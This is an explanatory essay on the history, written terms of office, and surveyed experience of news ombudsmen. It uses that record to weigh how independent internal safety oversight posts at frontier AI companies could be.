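# What the record of news ombudsmen shows about internal oversight roles at AI companies

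## What news ombudsmen do, and the posts at AI companies that resemble them

A news ombudsman investigates complaints about a news organisation's journalism and reports the findings, as an employee of that organisation or on contract to it. Some organisations call the post public editor or readers' editor. "Ombudsman" is Swedish for, roughly, "representative", and in Scandinavia it first meant an official who took up citizens' complaints against the state. News ombudsmen are unusual in that their employer pays them to criticise its work. Companies that build advanced AI have since set up broadly similar posts and boards to oversee the safety of their own products. Both arrangements raise the question of whether people who depend on a company can disclose findings that its managers would rather keep private.

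### One complaint, from receipt to finding

Suppose a viewer thinks a broadcaster's report on a hospital got the facts wrong and writes to the ombudsman, naming the published standard the report seems to have broken. *The Role of a News Ombudsman* (Sunderland, 2020) describes what usually follows. Sunderland oversaw editorial standards at Australia's public broadcaster and, when he wrote, ran the Organization of News Ombudsmen and Standards Editors (ONO), the profession's international association. He is therefore an advocate of the post, but that matters little for an account of procedure.

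The ombudsman first decides whether to take the case. One person with an assistant can handle only a few complaints a week, so editors usually still answer the routine ones. If the ombudsman accepts the complaint, the journalists responsible get a copy and have to say whether they think they made an error, and why. The ombudsman watches the report, questions anyone who may know more, and compares the report with the written standard. In the model procedure that Sunderland recommends, the newsroom then sees a draft decision and can make final comments. The ombudsman then rules on whether the report broke the standard, tells the viewer and the newsroom, and publishes the outcome as a short ruling or a column. At the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, the editors have six weeks to respond, and an investigation normally ends within three months.

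An ombudsman's finding can favour the newsroom. In *The Modern News Ombudsman*, a handbook for ONO, Dvorkin (2020) recalls telling the audience in 2006, as ombudsman at the American radio network NPR, that the network had done well not to republish the Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad on its website. When he found fault, managers could follow his recommendation or ignore it.

An ombudsman usually can't order anyone to do anything, but journalists cooperate partly because the ombudsman can report a refusal in a published column. Margaret Sullivan, public editor of the *New York Times* from 2012 to 2016, told Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, that staff more or less had to answer her because she could otherwise write that an editor had declined to comment. *The newspaper ombudsman* (Jacoby, 2014), a memoir by the first ombudsman of the *San Diego Union*, describes the same pressure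 over corrections at the *Sacramento Bee*. Editors there could refuse a correction recommended by their ombudsman, Thor Severson, but he could then criticise the refusal at length in print, and they soon found the column more painful than the correction.

### From the New York World to the present

The *New York World* set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play in 1913 to record and answer complaints from the public. Its first director, Isaac White, asked the paper's shipping reporter why so many of his shipwreck stories included the rescue of the ship's cat, and learned that the cats were routinely made up.

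In October 1922 the Tokyo newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* announced a committee on the same model. The paper promised to examine any article that drew an inquiry, correct errors and print a report, according to Harashima's *The Public Editor Role at the Asahi Shimbun*. Another Tokyo paper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, formed a staff committee in 1938 and had it start taking readers' complaints in 1951.

People in the field disagree about whether these committees count as ombudsmen. Maezawa (2014), who served on the *Yomiuri* committee, thinks they mostly do not. In *The controversy over the origins and functions of ombudsmanship*, he cites a 1997 survey in which 56 of 94 Japanese dailies had a department for checking their contents, with 481 staff in total. About 80% of the staff also held other posts, and the departments mostly circulated their results inside the newsroom. Maezawa compares this to quality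 control in a factory. Arthur Nauman, then ONO's executive secretary, disagreed and credited the Japanese papers with laying the basis for the later American post. Maezawa's distinction seems more useful, because many firms check their own work but far fewer tell outsiders what they find.

The American post grew out of what journalists in the 1960s called the credibility gap, readers' growing distrust of newspapers. In 1967 two well-known journalists, Ben Bagdikian in *Esquire* and A. H. Raskin in the *New York Times Magazine*, separately proposed that papers give the public a representative inside the paper. Within weeks, the editor of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* in Kentucky acted on the idea and gave the job to John Herchenroeder, a veteran of the paper, who became the first American news ombudsman. (Jacoby dates this to June 1967; the paper's own announcement, quoted in Nieman Lab's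 *From public to publics* (2021), came in July.) Herchenroeder took readers' calls, pressed for corrections and wrote a tough daily report to the editors, but the job did not require a column, so he worked largely out of public view. Regular columns became common as other papers adopted the idea, among them the *Washington Post* in 1970.

In *Addressing the "Error of our Ways" in Metajournalistic Discourse*, Roessner and Creech (2025) studied 204 articles, columns and letters from large American newspapers between 1960 and 1981. They conclude that the ombudsman allowed the press to answer its critics while keeping the authority to decide which criticisms were legitimate. This gave publishers their own reason to like the arrangement. A National News Council, which would have put some of that authority outside the industry, failed because too few news organisations accepted it.

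Nobody seems to have kept a consistent count of newspapers with ombudsmen. Nieman Lab puts the peak at about 35 and Sunderland puts it at more than forty, while Poynter says the post had spread to nearly 50 newspapers by 1980. Roessner and Creech count more than three dozen organisations that created the post in the decade or so after 1967, but they need not all have had one at the same time. Poynter's date is the hardest to accept, because Jacoby, an early president of ONO, put the total at 22 in 1982, including several in Canada. In 1986 another ONO president, whom Maezawa quotes, named seven North American cities with ombudsmen or reader advocates and said there were about three dozen more. A peak of around forty, some time after the early 1980s, would fit most of these figures.

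The decline is clearer. Newspapers lost revenue, and the salary of an in-house critic was easy to cut. The *Courier-Journal* dropped its pioneering post in 2008. By 2010 American outlets had fewer than 30 ombudsmen, according to ONO figures in *The Ethics Examiner and Media Councils* (2011). The *New York Times* did not create a public editor until 2003, after a scandal over a reporter's fabrications, and it abolished the post in 2017. Its publisher argued that critics on social media now kept watch on the paper. In 2021 Nieman Lab found six American members of ONO, four of them in public media, and doubted that the other two were ombudsmen in the strict sense.

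The post has survived better elsewhere. ONO had around fifty members worldwide in 2020. NPR also still has a public editor. Editor and Publisher reported in October 2026 that the University of Maryland's journalism college will host the post from January 2027 under a partnership with NPR (*NPR and University of Maryland partner to host public editor*).

### Five fundamentals, and a different job with a similar name

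Titles and duties vary widely, so a definition needs a minimum set of features. Sunderland offers five. The post is self-regulatory, meaning that the news organisation creates it rather than a government imposing it. It is independent, so the ombudsman reaches conclusions alone and does not answer to the editor-in-chief or the head of news. It is driven by standards, meaning that the ombudsman judges stories against a published code rather than personal taste. It is transparent and publicly accountable, which requires that the public can read the findings. It is also advisory, because management and the board decide what to do about the findings.

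A recent American appointment meets only part of this list. In September 2025 Paramount, the parent company of CBS News, named Kenneth Weinstein, a former think-tank head, as the network's ombudsman. He passes his findings to two Paramount executives (TheWrap, *Paramount Appoints Conservative Think Tank Ex-CEO Kenneth Weinstein as CBS News Ombudsman*), so he reports above the news division, as Sunderland would want. But his duties include no public role (Bauder, 2025, *CBS News' new ombudsman has background and duties that differ*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that viewers who had turned to him for a public response during a controversy at the network had not received one. The appointment also followed an agreement with the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, which is hard to reconcile with self-regulation. Private advice may well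 do some good inside CBS, but outsiders will find it very hard to tell such a post from a public-relations tool, meaning one that serves the employer's reputation and cannot, or does not, bring unwelcome findings to the public.

The fifth fundamental has had exceptions. The editor of the *San Diego Union* gave Jacoby absolute power over corrections, so the paper had to run any he wrote. Sunderland regards such powers as very rare. A more common way to give advice some weight is to require managers who reject a recommendation to explain why in public.

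Ombudsmen are easily confused with standards editors, who work mainly inside the organisation, writing and revising the editorial code, training journalists, and advising on difficult stories before they appear. An ombudsman investigates after publication, usually because someone outside has complained. Sunderland warns against giving both tasks to the same person, because nobody can credibly judge a story they advised on. The BBC's director of editorial policy is responsible for both, but different staff carry them out. At the time of Sunderland's report, thirteen advisers worked with programme makers and a separate team of seven investigated complaints.

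### Terms of office

Sunderland concedes that no ombudsman can be wholly independent of the organisation that created and funds the post. What an employer can do is write protections into the appointment. Five features matter most, and together they make up the terms of office:

- Appointment covers who chooses the ombudsman, and from where. Most of the early American papers picked senior members of their own staff. The *Washington Post* went outside, because its editor, Ben Bradlee, believed that only an outsider could be fully independent.
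- Removal concerns who can end the appointment early, and on what grounds. Together with the length of the term, it determines the holder's tenure. Dvorkin describes contracts of two or three years, often with a clause that allows dismissal only for "cause", such as dishonesty or absenteeism.
- The reporting line runs to the person or body to whom the ombudsman answers. Ideas about this have become stricter. ONO's guidelines of 1982, which Maezawa quotes, had ombudsmen answer to the person with the highest authority over the news department; Sunderland now rules that person out and prefers the chief executive and the board.
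- The publication right is the right to make findings public without the permission of those criticised. Jacoby had it in full, since his weekly column went into the paper unchanged.
- Access with resources means the freedom to question staff and obtain information, plus enough time, money and help to use it. An ombudsman who may ask anyone anything but works alone will still miss most of what goes wrong.

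These features describe independence on paper, meaning the protection in the written terms. Independence in practice is what an ombudsman has been able to investigate, and to say without losing the job, and it can be greater or smaller than the terms suggest. At the *Boston Globe* in 2005 and 2006, the publisher could read Richard Chacón's columns in draft and stop them, so his right to publish was weak. Chacón still wrote a column criticising the publisher for not disclosing a financial interest in the Boston Red Sox baseball team, and the publisher, though unhappy, let it run. Clark Hoyt, public editor of the *New York Times* from 2007 to 2010, told Poynter that the paper could dismiss him only if he did no work or broke its written ethics rules. Those terms gave Hoyt strong protection but did not protect the post, which the publisher abolished seven years after he left.

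### The nearest equivalents at AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks across many fields. These companies commonly publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A critic inside the company can use this framework roughly as an ombudsman uses a code of ethics, as a written standard for judging decisions. The closest match to the newspaper post would be a safety ombudsperson, a proposed official inside an AI company who would receive and investigate safety concerns independently of the managers responsible for the models.

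AI companies' existing oversight bodies share some features with news ombudsmen. Board safety committees, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversee management from above. Internal safety groups test models and advise on safeguards before release, which makes them more like standards editors than ombudsmen. Channels for staff concerns take complaints, though mostly from employees and in confidence. Advisory boards, often made up of outsiders, give opinions on safety or ethics but, like ombudsmen, cannot decide anything themselves. Some board committees and internal groups can make decisions, which may include delaying a model or requiring more safeguards before release. A committee that can stop a release could do its job without publishing anything, although outsiders would then struggle to learn whether it had used that power. An adviser whom managers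 are free to ignore depends much more on being able to say publicly that they have done so.

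## Written terms: how news organisations appoint, protect and dismiss ombudsmen

Written terms for news ombudsmen range from a full charter to a single page. The *Guardian*'s *Readers' editor terms of reference* (2009) cover the duties, access and protection from dismissal of the British daily's ombudsman. The *Washington Post* gave Andrew Alexander, its ombudsman from 2009, a one-page contract. For the *New York Times*, the evidence comes from interviews with former public editors, done for a University of Missouri master's project and published by Poynter. Interviews are weaker evidence than a published text because people tend to remember the clauses that mattered to them. At ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, an act of parliament includes the ombudsman's protections.

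The table compares these posts on the five terms of office. It also includes the heads of editorial standards at the BBC and at YLE, Finland's public broadcaster, who do some of an ombudsman's work. The broadcasters' terms are as Sunderland described them in 2020. A dash marks a term that neither he nor the former public editors described.

| Post | Appointment | Removal and tenure | Reporting line | Publication right | Access and resources |
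|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* readers' editor | The Scott Trust, which owns the paper, on the editor-in-chief's advice | Two-year renewable term in 2009, three years by 2024; under the 2009 terms, only a vote of the Trust can end it early | Scott Trust | Regular column without prior approval | May attend news and budget meetings; office of four in 2011 |
| *Washington Post* ombudsman (until 2013) | An outsider, on contract | Two years, in one case with an optional third | Nobody, according to Alexander | Weekly column on the editorial page | Office in the newsroom |
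| *New York Times* public editor (until 2017) | — | Dismissal only for doing no work or breaking the ethics rules, according to Clark Hoyt | Publisher | Blog, plus a print column every other Sunday under Margaret Sullivan | Staff expected to answer questions |
| ERR ombudsman | Management board, with the supervisory board's consent | Only with the supervisory board's consent | Both boards | Publishes the most important decisions | One person with administrative support |
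| BBC director of editorial policy | — | — | Director-General | Complaints unit regularly publishes outcomes | 13 advisers and, separately, 7 investigators |
| YLE head of journalistic standards | — | — | Five editors-in-chief | Regular articles on ethics | One person, plus an ethics specialist under each editor |

### Protection against dismissal

The simplest way for an editor or owner to respond to a column they dislike is to get rid of its writer. A fixed term makes this harder, because the employer has to wait for the term to end or break the contract. *The Washington Post* used two-year terms, as Adweek's *Howell's Out, Alexander's In As WaPo Ombudsman* reported in Alexander's case. When the *Post* hired his successor, Patrick Pexton, it told readers that his contract guaranteed him editorial independence.

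Alexander recalled that his wife, an attorney, read his one-page contract and asked who could fire him, and neither of them could work it out. He took this as a mark of extraordinary freedom, and he said the paper never interfered with his work. But it was also a gap in the drafting, because failing to name anyone who could dismiss him did not rule out dismissal. He was still in a much stronger position than the reader representative who took over the ombudsman's mail in 2013, a *Post* employee who knew the paper could fire him at any time, according to Media Matters' *Washington Post Replaces Ombudsman With Part-Time Employee Pulled From Retirement* (2013).

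More careful employers limit early dismissal by restricting either who can decide it or what the grounds can be. Chris Elliott, readers' editor of the *Guardian* from 2010 to 2016, told the Leveson Inquiry into the British press that only a vote of the entire Scott Trust could dismiss him (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 January 2012*, 2012). The *Guardian*'s 2009 terms list no grounds, so the trustees could in principle remove a readers' editor for being troublesome. The *New York Times* restricted the grounds in Hoyt's case, which protects a critic as long as whoever judges those grounds does so honestly. An ombudsman would therefore want both protections. Sunderland reports that employers commonly require management and the board to approve a dismissal jointly, and that some let the ombudsman serve out a fixed term unless he or she resigns or is guilty of misconduct.

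Estonia's arrangement is probably the hardest of these to undo. Under section 31 of the Estonian Public Broadcasting Act, the broadcaster's managers can remove the ombudsman only if its supervisory board agrees. Parliament appoints the board's nine members, one from each party group and four broadcasting experts, so managers would have to persuade people from rival parties. Sunderland cites the arrangement as a way to prevent arbitrary dismissal, but he also requires self-regulation, under which governments should have no part in choosing or dismissing an ombudsman. The Estonian arrangement is hard to reconcile with that requirement, because the law created the post and politicians choose the board that must approve a dismissal. Spreading the seats across parties reduces the risk of political control but does not remove it.

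### Renewal and the next job

A fixed term that the employer can renew protects an ombudsman least in its final months, when one who wants to stay has a reason to criticise the paper less. Deborah Howell, Alexander's predecessor at the *Post*, had a two-year contract with a possible third year by mutual agreement, according to Adweek's *Newhouse's Bureau Chief Ready for Post Onslaught*. The *Guardian*'s 2009 terms allow reappointment and set no maximum. Elliott stayed for nearly six years and his successor, Paul Chadwick, for four, so both needed at least one renewal.

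A limit of one term would remove this motive. Edward Schumacher-Matos, then the ombudsman of the American network NPR, made a similar point in *Fear And Trust At 'The Washington Post'* (2013), a column published by New Hampshire Public Radio. Before arguing that public media must keep their ombudsmen, he said he was not pleading for his own job, because his contract was time-limited and he would be leaving. The drawback of a strict limit is that the organisation loses its critic at about the time he or she has learned where to look for problems.

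A term limit also makes the ombudsman think about the next job, which may be back in the newsroom. Jeffrey Dvorkin, NPR's first ombudsman, told Poynter (2017) that news organisations in other countries were no longer letting mid-career journalists take the post for a couple of years and then return to reporting or editing. An ombudsman who returns will soon be asking for assignments from the editors they have been criticising, and a ban on dismissal during the term does not prevent this. The *Post* mostly avoided the problem by hiring outsiders.

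The Brazilian daily *Folha de S.Paulo* is known for a different remedy, protecting the ombudsman's job for a period after the mandate ends. This should deter editors from firing a returning ombudsman in revenge, but it would do less to prevent quieter retaliation, such as dull assignments or denied promotions. *Folha* appointed its first ombudsman in 1989 and has kept the post. Rosas (2015) found that most of the Brazilian papers that followed gave theirs up quickly, and that by 2014 only *Folha* and *O Povo*, a paper in Ceará, still had one. This is weak evidence that the job-protection clause preserved the post, because a paper committed enough to adopt the clause might have kept the post anyway.

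Ambition can also cause problems at the start of an appointment. In *Witness Statement of Chris Elliott* (2011), Elliott said he believed that one or two American ombudsmen had taken the job after failing to get another senior editorial post. He thought such appointments tended to end badly because the holder began with a grievance.

A fixed term, like Hoyt's protections, safeguards the ombudsman but does not stop the news organisation from abolishing the job. The day after Pexton's two-year term ended, the *Post* announced that it was abolishing the job, so it never had to dismiss him.

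### Who the ombudsman answers to

An ombudsman who answers to the editor has to criticise his or her own boss. In 2012 the ombudsman of the London *Sunday Times* was an associate editor, in effect third in command, and the paper sometimes asked his view of stories before it ran them. The editor, John Witherow, told the Leveson Inquiry that the ombudsman took a robust line on complaints but was only "quasi-independent because he works for me".

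The Scott Trust, which exists to secure the *Guardian*'s finances and editorial independence, appoints both the editor and the readers' editor, and both answer to it. Three trustees interviewed Elliott for the job of readers' editor. He had been the paper's managing editor for ten years, but he attributed his independence to answering to the Trust rather than to the editor-in-chief. When the Trust chose Elisabeth Ribbans to succeed Chadwick, Press Gazette reported that she too would answer directly to the Trust.

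The editor-in-chief still has some influence over the role, however. Under the governance framework that its board approved in February 2024, the Scott Trust appoints the readers' editor on the advice of the editor-in-chief, who also sits on the board (Scott Trust, 2025). So the person with most to fear from the readers' editor helps to make the appointment and belongs to the body that receives the readers' editor's reports. The board also holds closed sessions without the editor-in-chief, and would presumably have to use one to consider a serious complaint about the editor-in-chief. The framework sets out the Trust's power to remove the editor-in-chief but has no clause on removing the readers' editor, though the 2009 voting rule may well survive in the separate terms of reference.

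The readers' editor's annual report goes to the Trust's committee on governance and reputation. The committee has no role in editorial decisions, so the report does not go to the people it criticises. But the committee's members are also responsible for the *Guardian*'s reputation with its readers, so they may treat the report as a list of embarrassments to manage.

At the *New York Times*, Sullivan answered to the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger. A publisher can welcome a critic more easily than an editor can, because the publisher wants the paper to look accountable and did not edit the story being criticised. Sullivan recalled that Sulzberger wanted her to be tough and would often drop by to praise a column that he knew had upset the newsroom. But a reporting line protects an ombudsman only from people who rank below the person the ombudsman reports to. An ombudsman who answers to the publisher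 is badly placed to investigate the publisher's own conduct, as Richard Chacón had to at the *Boston Globe*.

Public broadcasters vary more. The BBC's director of editorial policy answers to the Director-General, who runs the corporation and has the final say within it on complaints rulings. Since 2017, viewers unhappy with the result have been able to take most complaints to Ofcom, the government's communications regulator. YLE's head of journalistic standards answers to five editors-in-chief, the arrangement that Sunderland warns against. That matters less than it would at a newspaper, because YLE's standards chief mainly gives advice. The Council for Mass Media, an independent body that Finnish news organisations set up more than fifty years ago, investigates complaints about YLE's journalism and rules on them.

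### Space to publish and power over corrections

An ombudsman also needs guaranteed space, because refusing to print a column attracts much less attention than firing the ombudsman. The *Guardian*'s terms provide for a regular column, weekly where possible, which staff may not vet except for fact, style, spelling and grammar. An obstructive editor might stretch the exception for facts, but could not easily use it to stop the column altogether.

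The *Post* also protected its ombudsmen's space by running their columns in the editorial pages, which the news editors they criticised did not control. This arrangement was 43 years old when Washingtonian published *The Washington Post May Cut Its Ombudsman Position* (2013). The reader representative who followed had no guaranteed weekly column and, as UPI (2013) reported, answered to the editor of the editorial page. A role can also have no public outlet at all, like the one at CBS News, in which case managers have no published criticism to suppress.

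Elliott could also order corrections, which most ombudsmen can only recommend. This power was stronger in practice than in his terms of reference, under which the readers' editor decides on corrections and apologies "in consultation with" the editor or managing editor. The inquiry's lawyer asked whether that gave them a veto. Elliott said he consulted them and then decided himself. Alan Rusbridger, the editor, agreed, and said he sometimes tried to change Elliott's mind but Elliott usually ignored him.

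The same clause limits the readers' editor's power over corrections. The power does not extend to complaints already before the Press Complaints Commission, then the British press's own complaints body, or to cases where a correction might harm the paper's defence in a legal action or bear on legal or other action by the journalists concerned. An employer's reason for this is understandable, since an admission in print could lose a case in court, but it removes the power in some of the disputes that could cost the paper most. The clause on the column has no such exception, so on its wording a readers' editor could still write about the matter.

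ERR's ombudsman cannot order a correction, but managers who reject his recommendations have to give reasons.

### Access and staff

The *Guardian*'s readers' editor has a right of access to the editor, the daily news conference, and meetings of department heads and about the budget. The terms also require the editor to make sure that staff cooperate fully and promptly, including those in the management and commercial departments when a complaint about editorial content involves them. Yet Elliott told the inquiry that the journalists' own contracts did not require them to cooperate with him. They did so because it was part of the paper's culture, and he had rarely needed to press the point. At a paper with less willing staff, a readers' editor would have had to ask the editor to enforce the obligation, even when the complaint was about the editor.

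Elliott named lack of time and the volume of email as the biggest limits on his effectiveness. His office consisted of himself, an associate editor who handled daily corrections, and two administrators, one of them part-time. It received about 26,000 complaints and queries in 2010. The office answered 30 or 40 of the about 100 emails that arrived each day, and could promise to deal only with significant errors.

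Other organisations have had fewer people doing this work relative to their size. The ombudsman at the Dutch broadcaster NPO covers journalism across the country's public broadcasting outlets with one assistant and an occasional intern. She can open investigations without waiting for a complaint, which is valuable, but so small an office can seldom do it. She normally considers only complaints about content less than six months old. Rusbridger suggested as a rule of thumb that any paper with more than 100 staff could spare one person for the work. The *Guardian* and its Sunday sister paper, the *Observer*, had two readers' editors for about 600 staff.

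### The objection from employment

All these clauses are promises from an employer, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether anyone can be independent of the company that pays them. Sunderland concedes that nobody can be completely independent, but replies that this makes it more important to set the right duties, reporting line and rules on hiring and firing.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Ombudsmen depend on their employer because it can dismiss them, decline to renew their contracts or deny them space in the paper, and written terms can limit each of these powers. Such terms have much less effect on loyalty. Hoyt had strong protection against dismissal, yet he noticed that although he worked for the public, he was often explaining the values of the *Times* to its readers. That need not be corrupt, because the paper is sometimes right. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether an ombudsman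 agrees with the newsroom on the merits or has come to think as it does.

Academic work on how to design an effective ombudsman post includes Christopher Meyers's *Creating an Effective Newspaper Ombudsman Position* (2000) and Andrew Cline's *Ethics and ethos* (2008). A later paper, *The Ethics Examiner and Media Councils*, puts less weight on job security than Sunderland does and more on contact with the public. It identifies the post's greatest failure as giving the ombudsman's work too little voice and visibility, and warns against promoting "an apologist from within the ranks". It proposes replacing the ombudsman with an "ethics examiner", who would lead a conversation with the community and work with media councils, which hear complaints from outside any one newsroom. Elliott, by contrast, thought an ombudsman should broadly believe in the organisation's principles, and that staff should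 believe in the post. The disagreement is partly about what the ombudsman is for. Elliott's kind of ombudsman will probably get more cooperation from journalists, but an ethics examiner would be less likely to absorb their assumptions.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* experimented with paying for outside oversight itself. It hired four journalists to act as public editors for the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, MSNBC and CNN, without consulting those news organisations. Sullivan granted that a critic paid by someone else is independent, but she doubted that the four could see the complaints coming in. Hoyt noted that the news organisations had no obligation to answer them. Kyle Pope, the magazine's editor, replied that the organisations had mostly cooperated and that the columns quoted their senior people. That cooperation has some value, but it is voluntary, and a newsroom can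 stop when the questions become unwelcome. An employer that pays an ombudsman can also tell staff to answer the ombudsman's questions, while an outside critic lacks that backing.

Several organisations have an internal ombudsman whose work can be reviewed by someone outside. The *Guardian* had an external ombudsman, John Willis, who came from television. He examined whether the paper's internal readers' editor had handled a complaint fairly and competently, and did not normally reinvestigate the complaint itself. People dissatisfied with NPO's ombudsman can appeal to an independent judge, and in Estonia they can go to the national press council. These appeals help a complainant whose ombudsman has favoured the employer, but they do little for an ombudsman under pressure from the employer, because the complainant brings the appeal.

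### What the wording leaves open

A charter is good evidence of what an employer was prepared to promise, and some employers clearly regard the promise as a sacrifice. Rusbridger told the inquiry that he gave away control over part of his newspaper by signing a contract that barred him from intervening in Elliott's work. He suspected that other editors resisted having a readers' editor for this reason. Elliott's *In defence of the public editor* (2018) made a similar point years later, calling independence the key to the role and "often very hard for news organisations to live with". Editors would have little reason to avoid signing such clauses if they had no effect.

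A clause may not hold when somebody needs it. The *Guardian*'s wording on corrections proved stronger in practice than on paper because an editor who believed in the post chose not to exploit an ambiguous phrase. A less sympathetic successor could read the same phrase as giving the editor a say. The two men's evidence about that clause also concerned routine disagreements over whether an item needed an apology or only a clarification. The rule that only the whole Scott Trust can dismiss a readers' editor is meant for a much worse dispute, and its text does not show how the trustees would vote if an editor they valued wanted the readers' editor gone.

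## Surveys and interviews: what ombudsmen and their colleagues say about the job

Only people who have worked under an ombudsman's contract can say what the employer's promises meant in practice. Researchers and journalists have asked them, and sometimes their editors and newsroom colleagues too. There were never many ombudsmen to ask. The United States had 29 news ombudsmen in 1984, according to *What do ombudsmen do?* (Tate, 1984). Around 2000, about 35 of the country's 1,489 daily papers had one, according to *Increasingly, newspapers call on ombudsmen to cure what ails them* (Moses, 2014), a reprint of an article from that time. Even a survey that every American ombudsman answered would have covered only a few dozen people, nearly all of whom had an interest in the post's good reputation.

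### A job its holders could not define

James Ettema and Theodore Glasser surveyed American ombudsmen for *Public Accountability or Public Relations?* (1987) to find out whether they were critics of the press or public-relations staff. The answers were mixed. The ombudsmen rated some typical public-relations activities as very important to their work, but did not recognise them as public relations when asked directly. Ettema and Glasser concluded that even ombudsmen could not define their post unambiguously, according to *The ombudsman's role in the eyes of the newsroom* (2002) by Fidalgo, a former ombudsman of the Portuguese daily *Público*.

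One reason is that employers had rarely defined the job either. Jacoby recalls that in the early years each new ombudsman more or less had to write the job description, and that the work differed at every paper. By 1984, 21 of the 29 American ombudsmen wrote regular columns, while the other eight worked behind the scenes through memos, newsletters and phone calls. The ombudsmen's combined answers could look ambiguous even if each of them had a clear idea of their own job.

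Ettema and Glasser also saw a conflict that a better job description would not remove. They called the ombudsman a servant of two masters, the readers and the newspaper. They wrote that editors reject a strong ombudsman who would speak for readers, because they expect trouble with newsroom morale, and also reject a weak one who would speak for the paper, because that would be mere public relations. So the ombudsman gets a role somewhere between the two and has to find out its limits.

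Fidalgo thinks ombudsmen can cope with divided loyalties. In his experience, they readily admit to being loyal to both readers and the paper, and they balance the two from day to day. This is believable for most complaints, where an honest correction serves both, but less reassuring for the rare finding that would seriously harm the paper.

### Whether public relations and accountability conflict

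*The Ombudsman Puzzle* (Dorroh, 2005) reports that Neil Nemeth, a communication scholar at Purdue University Calumet, found a widespread perception that ombudsmen are public-relations agents for their employers. Michael Getler of the *Washington Post* responded, in an interview with Dorroh, that he did not want to use his column to make excuses for the paper. Mike Needs of the *Akron Beacon Journal*, whom Dorroh also interviewed, was more relaxed about the public-relations label and felt successful when an angry phone call ended as a reasonable conversation.

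Some ombudsmen have gone further and cited goodwill as a reason to have the post. A readers' representative at the *Los Angeles Times* told The Christian Science Monitor that 526 subscribers had cancelled for "editorial reasons" in the year before her office began handling complaints. The number fell to 43 in the year to March 2000. Her office may well have helped, but it could also have changed how the paper recorded subscribers' reasons for cancelling.

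Much of this disagreement seems to be about what "public relations" means. Nearly every ombudsman does some of it in the sense of explaining how the paper works and calming people down, and can still tell readers that the paper was wrong. Public relations in the sense of protecting the paper's reputation from the ombudsman's own findings is incompatible with the job. A survey question that doesn't define the term leaves respondents to choose a meaning, which may be why the ombudsmen in Ettema and Glasser's survey valued the activities but did not accept the name.

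Glasser also argued that even ombudsmen with the best motives usually criticise an individual's error of judgment and seldom question the newsroom values and institutional standards behind it. Delap's interviews with Canadian ombudsmen in the late 1980s, reported in *Limited Visions*, partly support him. Barry Mullin of the *Winnipeg Free Press* said he could see a glaring error in the paper and get no call about it. He also said of the job, "You become an apologist for some of the failings of the newspaper."

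Clair Balfour, who handled more than 3,000 complaints at the *Montreal Gazette* in 1987, defended concentrating on small problems. He argued that an ombudsman who solves enough of them in a consistent way sets standards for the whole paper. This could work for recurring mistakes that readers notice. It would do little about a management decision that no reader knows enough to complain about, so an ombudsman could be honest about errors without addressing the most important questions.

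### The Dutch surveys

American researchers paid little attention to ombudsmen in other countries, as the European Journalism Observatory's *The Mediators* points out. Dutch researchers have filled part of the gap. In *Readers' Advocates or Newspapers' Ambassadors?*, van Dalen and Deuze (2006) divided ombudsmen at newspapers in the Netherlands into those who held journalists to their profession's ethical standards and those who mostly did public relations and marketing.

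This division is too simple, according to Evers, Groenhart and van Groesen (2009), in *De Nieuwsombudsman*, whose subtitle asks whether the ombudsman is a watchdog or a fig leaf. They list at least six types:

- an independent ombudsman with a charter
- an ombudsman without a charter
- someone who does the job on the side
- someone who also has marketing or public-relations duties
- a lawyer who tries to prevent damages claims and other proceedings
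- an official who monitors journalistic content and censors it where necessary

For the Dutch part of the study, Evers searched newspapers' websites and contacted the ombudsmen and readers' editors by phone or email. In November 2008 he found ombudsmen or readers' editors at 12 news organisations. Only the ombudsmen of the daily *de Volkskrant* and the public broadcaster NOS combined a full-time post with a charter and a weekly column. Most of the others fitted the role around other duties. The readers' editor of *De Gelderlander* also coordinated internships and looked after the puzzles, and the one at *BN/De Stem* watched the budget and processed expense claims. At *Tubantia* the readers' editor had a charter, but a member of the chief editor's team wrote the column.

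In two cases the chief editors had said explicitly that they did not want a critical readers' editor. One of those two readers' editors had a charter that guaranteed independence. Someone who read only the charter would not have learned that the readers' editor lacked independence in practice.

The international part of the study produced more flattering results. Evers and colleagues handed out a questionnaire at ONO's conference in Stockholm in May 2008. About forty people attended, 25 of them ombudsmen, and 18 people returned the questionnaire, including three who had already left the post. All 18 had handled complaints, 13 also mediated between the newsroom and the public, and 12 monitored the news for fairness and care. None reported doing marketing or public-relations work.

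That zero may not be typical of the profession. An employer who pays for a trip to a conference of ombudsmen probably takes the post fairly seriously, and few people there would want to tick a box marked "PR". Evers and colleagues warn that the answers may not be fully representative, and they conclude from the whole study that truly independent ombudsmen are a small minority. Evers surveyed ONO members again in 2011 for the article *The news ombudsman* (2013), but that survey would also miss ombudsmen who never joined the association.

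### What ombudsmen say protected them

The Stockholm answers are more useful on working conditions, because respondents have less room to flatter themselves when asked who reads a column in advance. Eleven of the 18 respondents had a charter. All 11 charters covered the ombudsman's independence, but only three covered accountability, which is one of the terms that matter most in a dispute.

Ombudsmen with a charter tended to have better reporting lines. Only one of the 11 respondents with a charter answered to the editor-in-chief, compared with four of the seven without one. Most of the rest answered to senior management or a board, and four said they answered to nobody. With only 18 respondents, this is weak evidence of a link, and it doesn't show that charters improve reporting lines, since an employer who wants an independent ombudsman may well provide both.

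Sixteen respondents said the newsroom had to cooperate with their investigations, and four said it had to accept their findings. All 17 who had a column or a similar outlet chose their own subjects. Four ombudsmen routinely showed the editor-in-chief their columns before publication, eight sometimes did and three did not. Nearly all said this was only for the editor's information, but one needed approval, and another who shared columns in advance said the practice was not really right.

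In 2020 interviews published by Poynter, several of eight former ombudsmen said their contracts or reporting lines had helped them. One was Elizabeth Jensen, who answered to NPR's chief executive. Some also described help that no contract had promised. Jamie Gold, who held the post at the *Los Angeles Times* from 2001 to 2011, said the editors backed her when she sensed that something was wrong, even if a few journalists wanted to hide it. Hoyt remembered walking through the *New York Times* newsroom during a tense investigation and hearing a very senior editor say quietly, "Don't back down."

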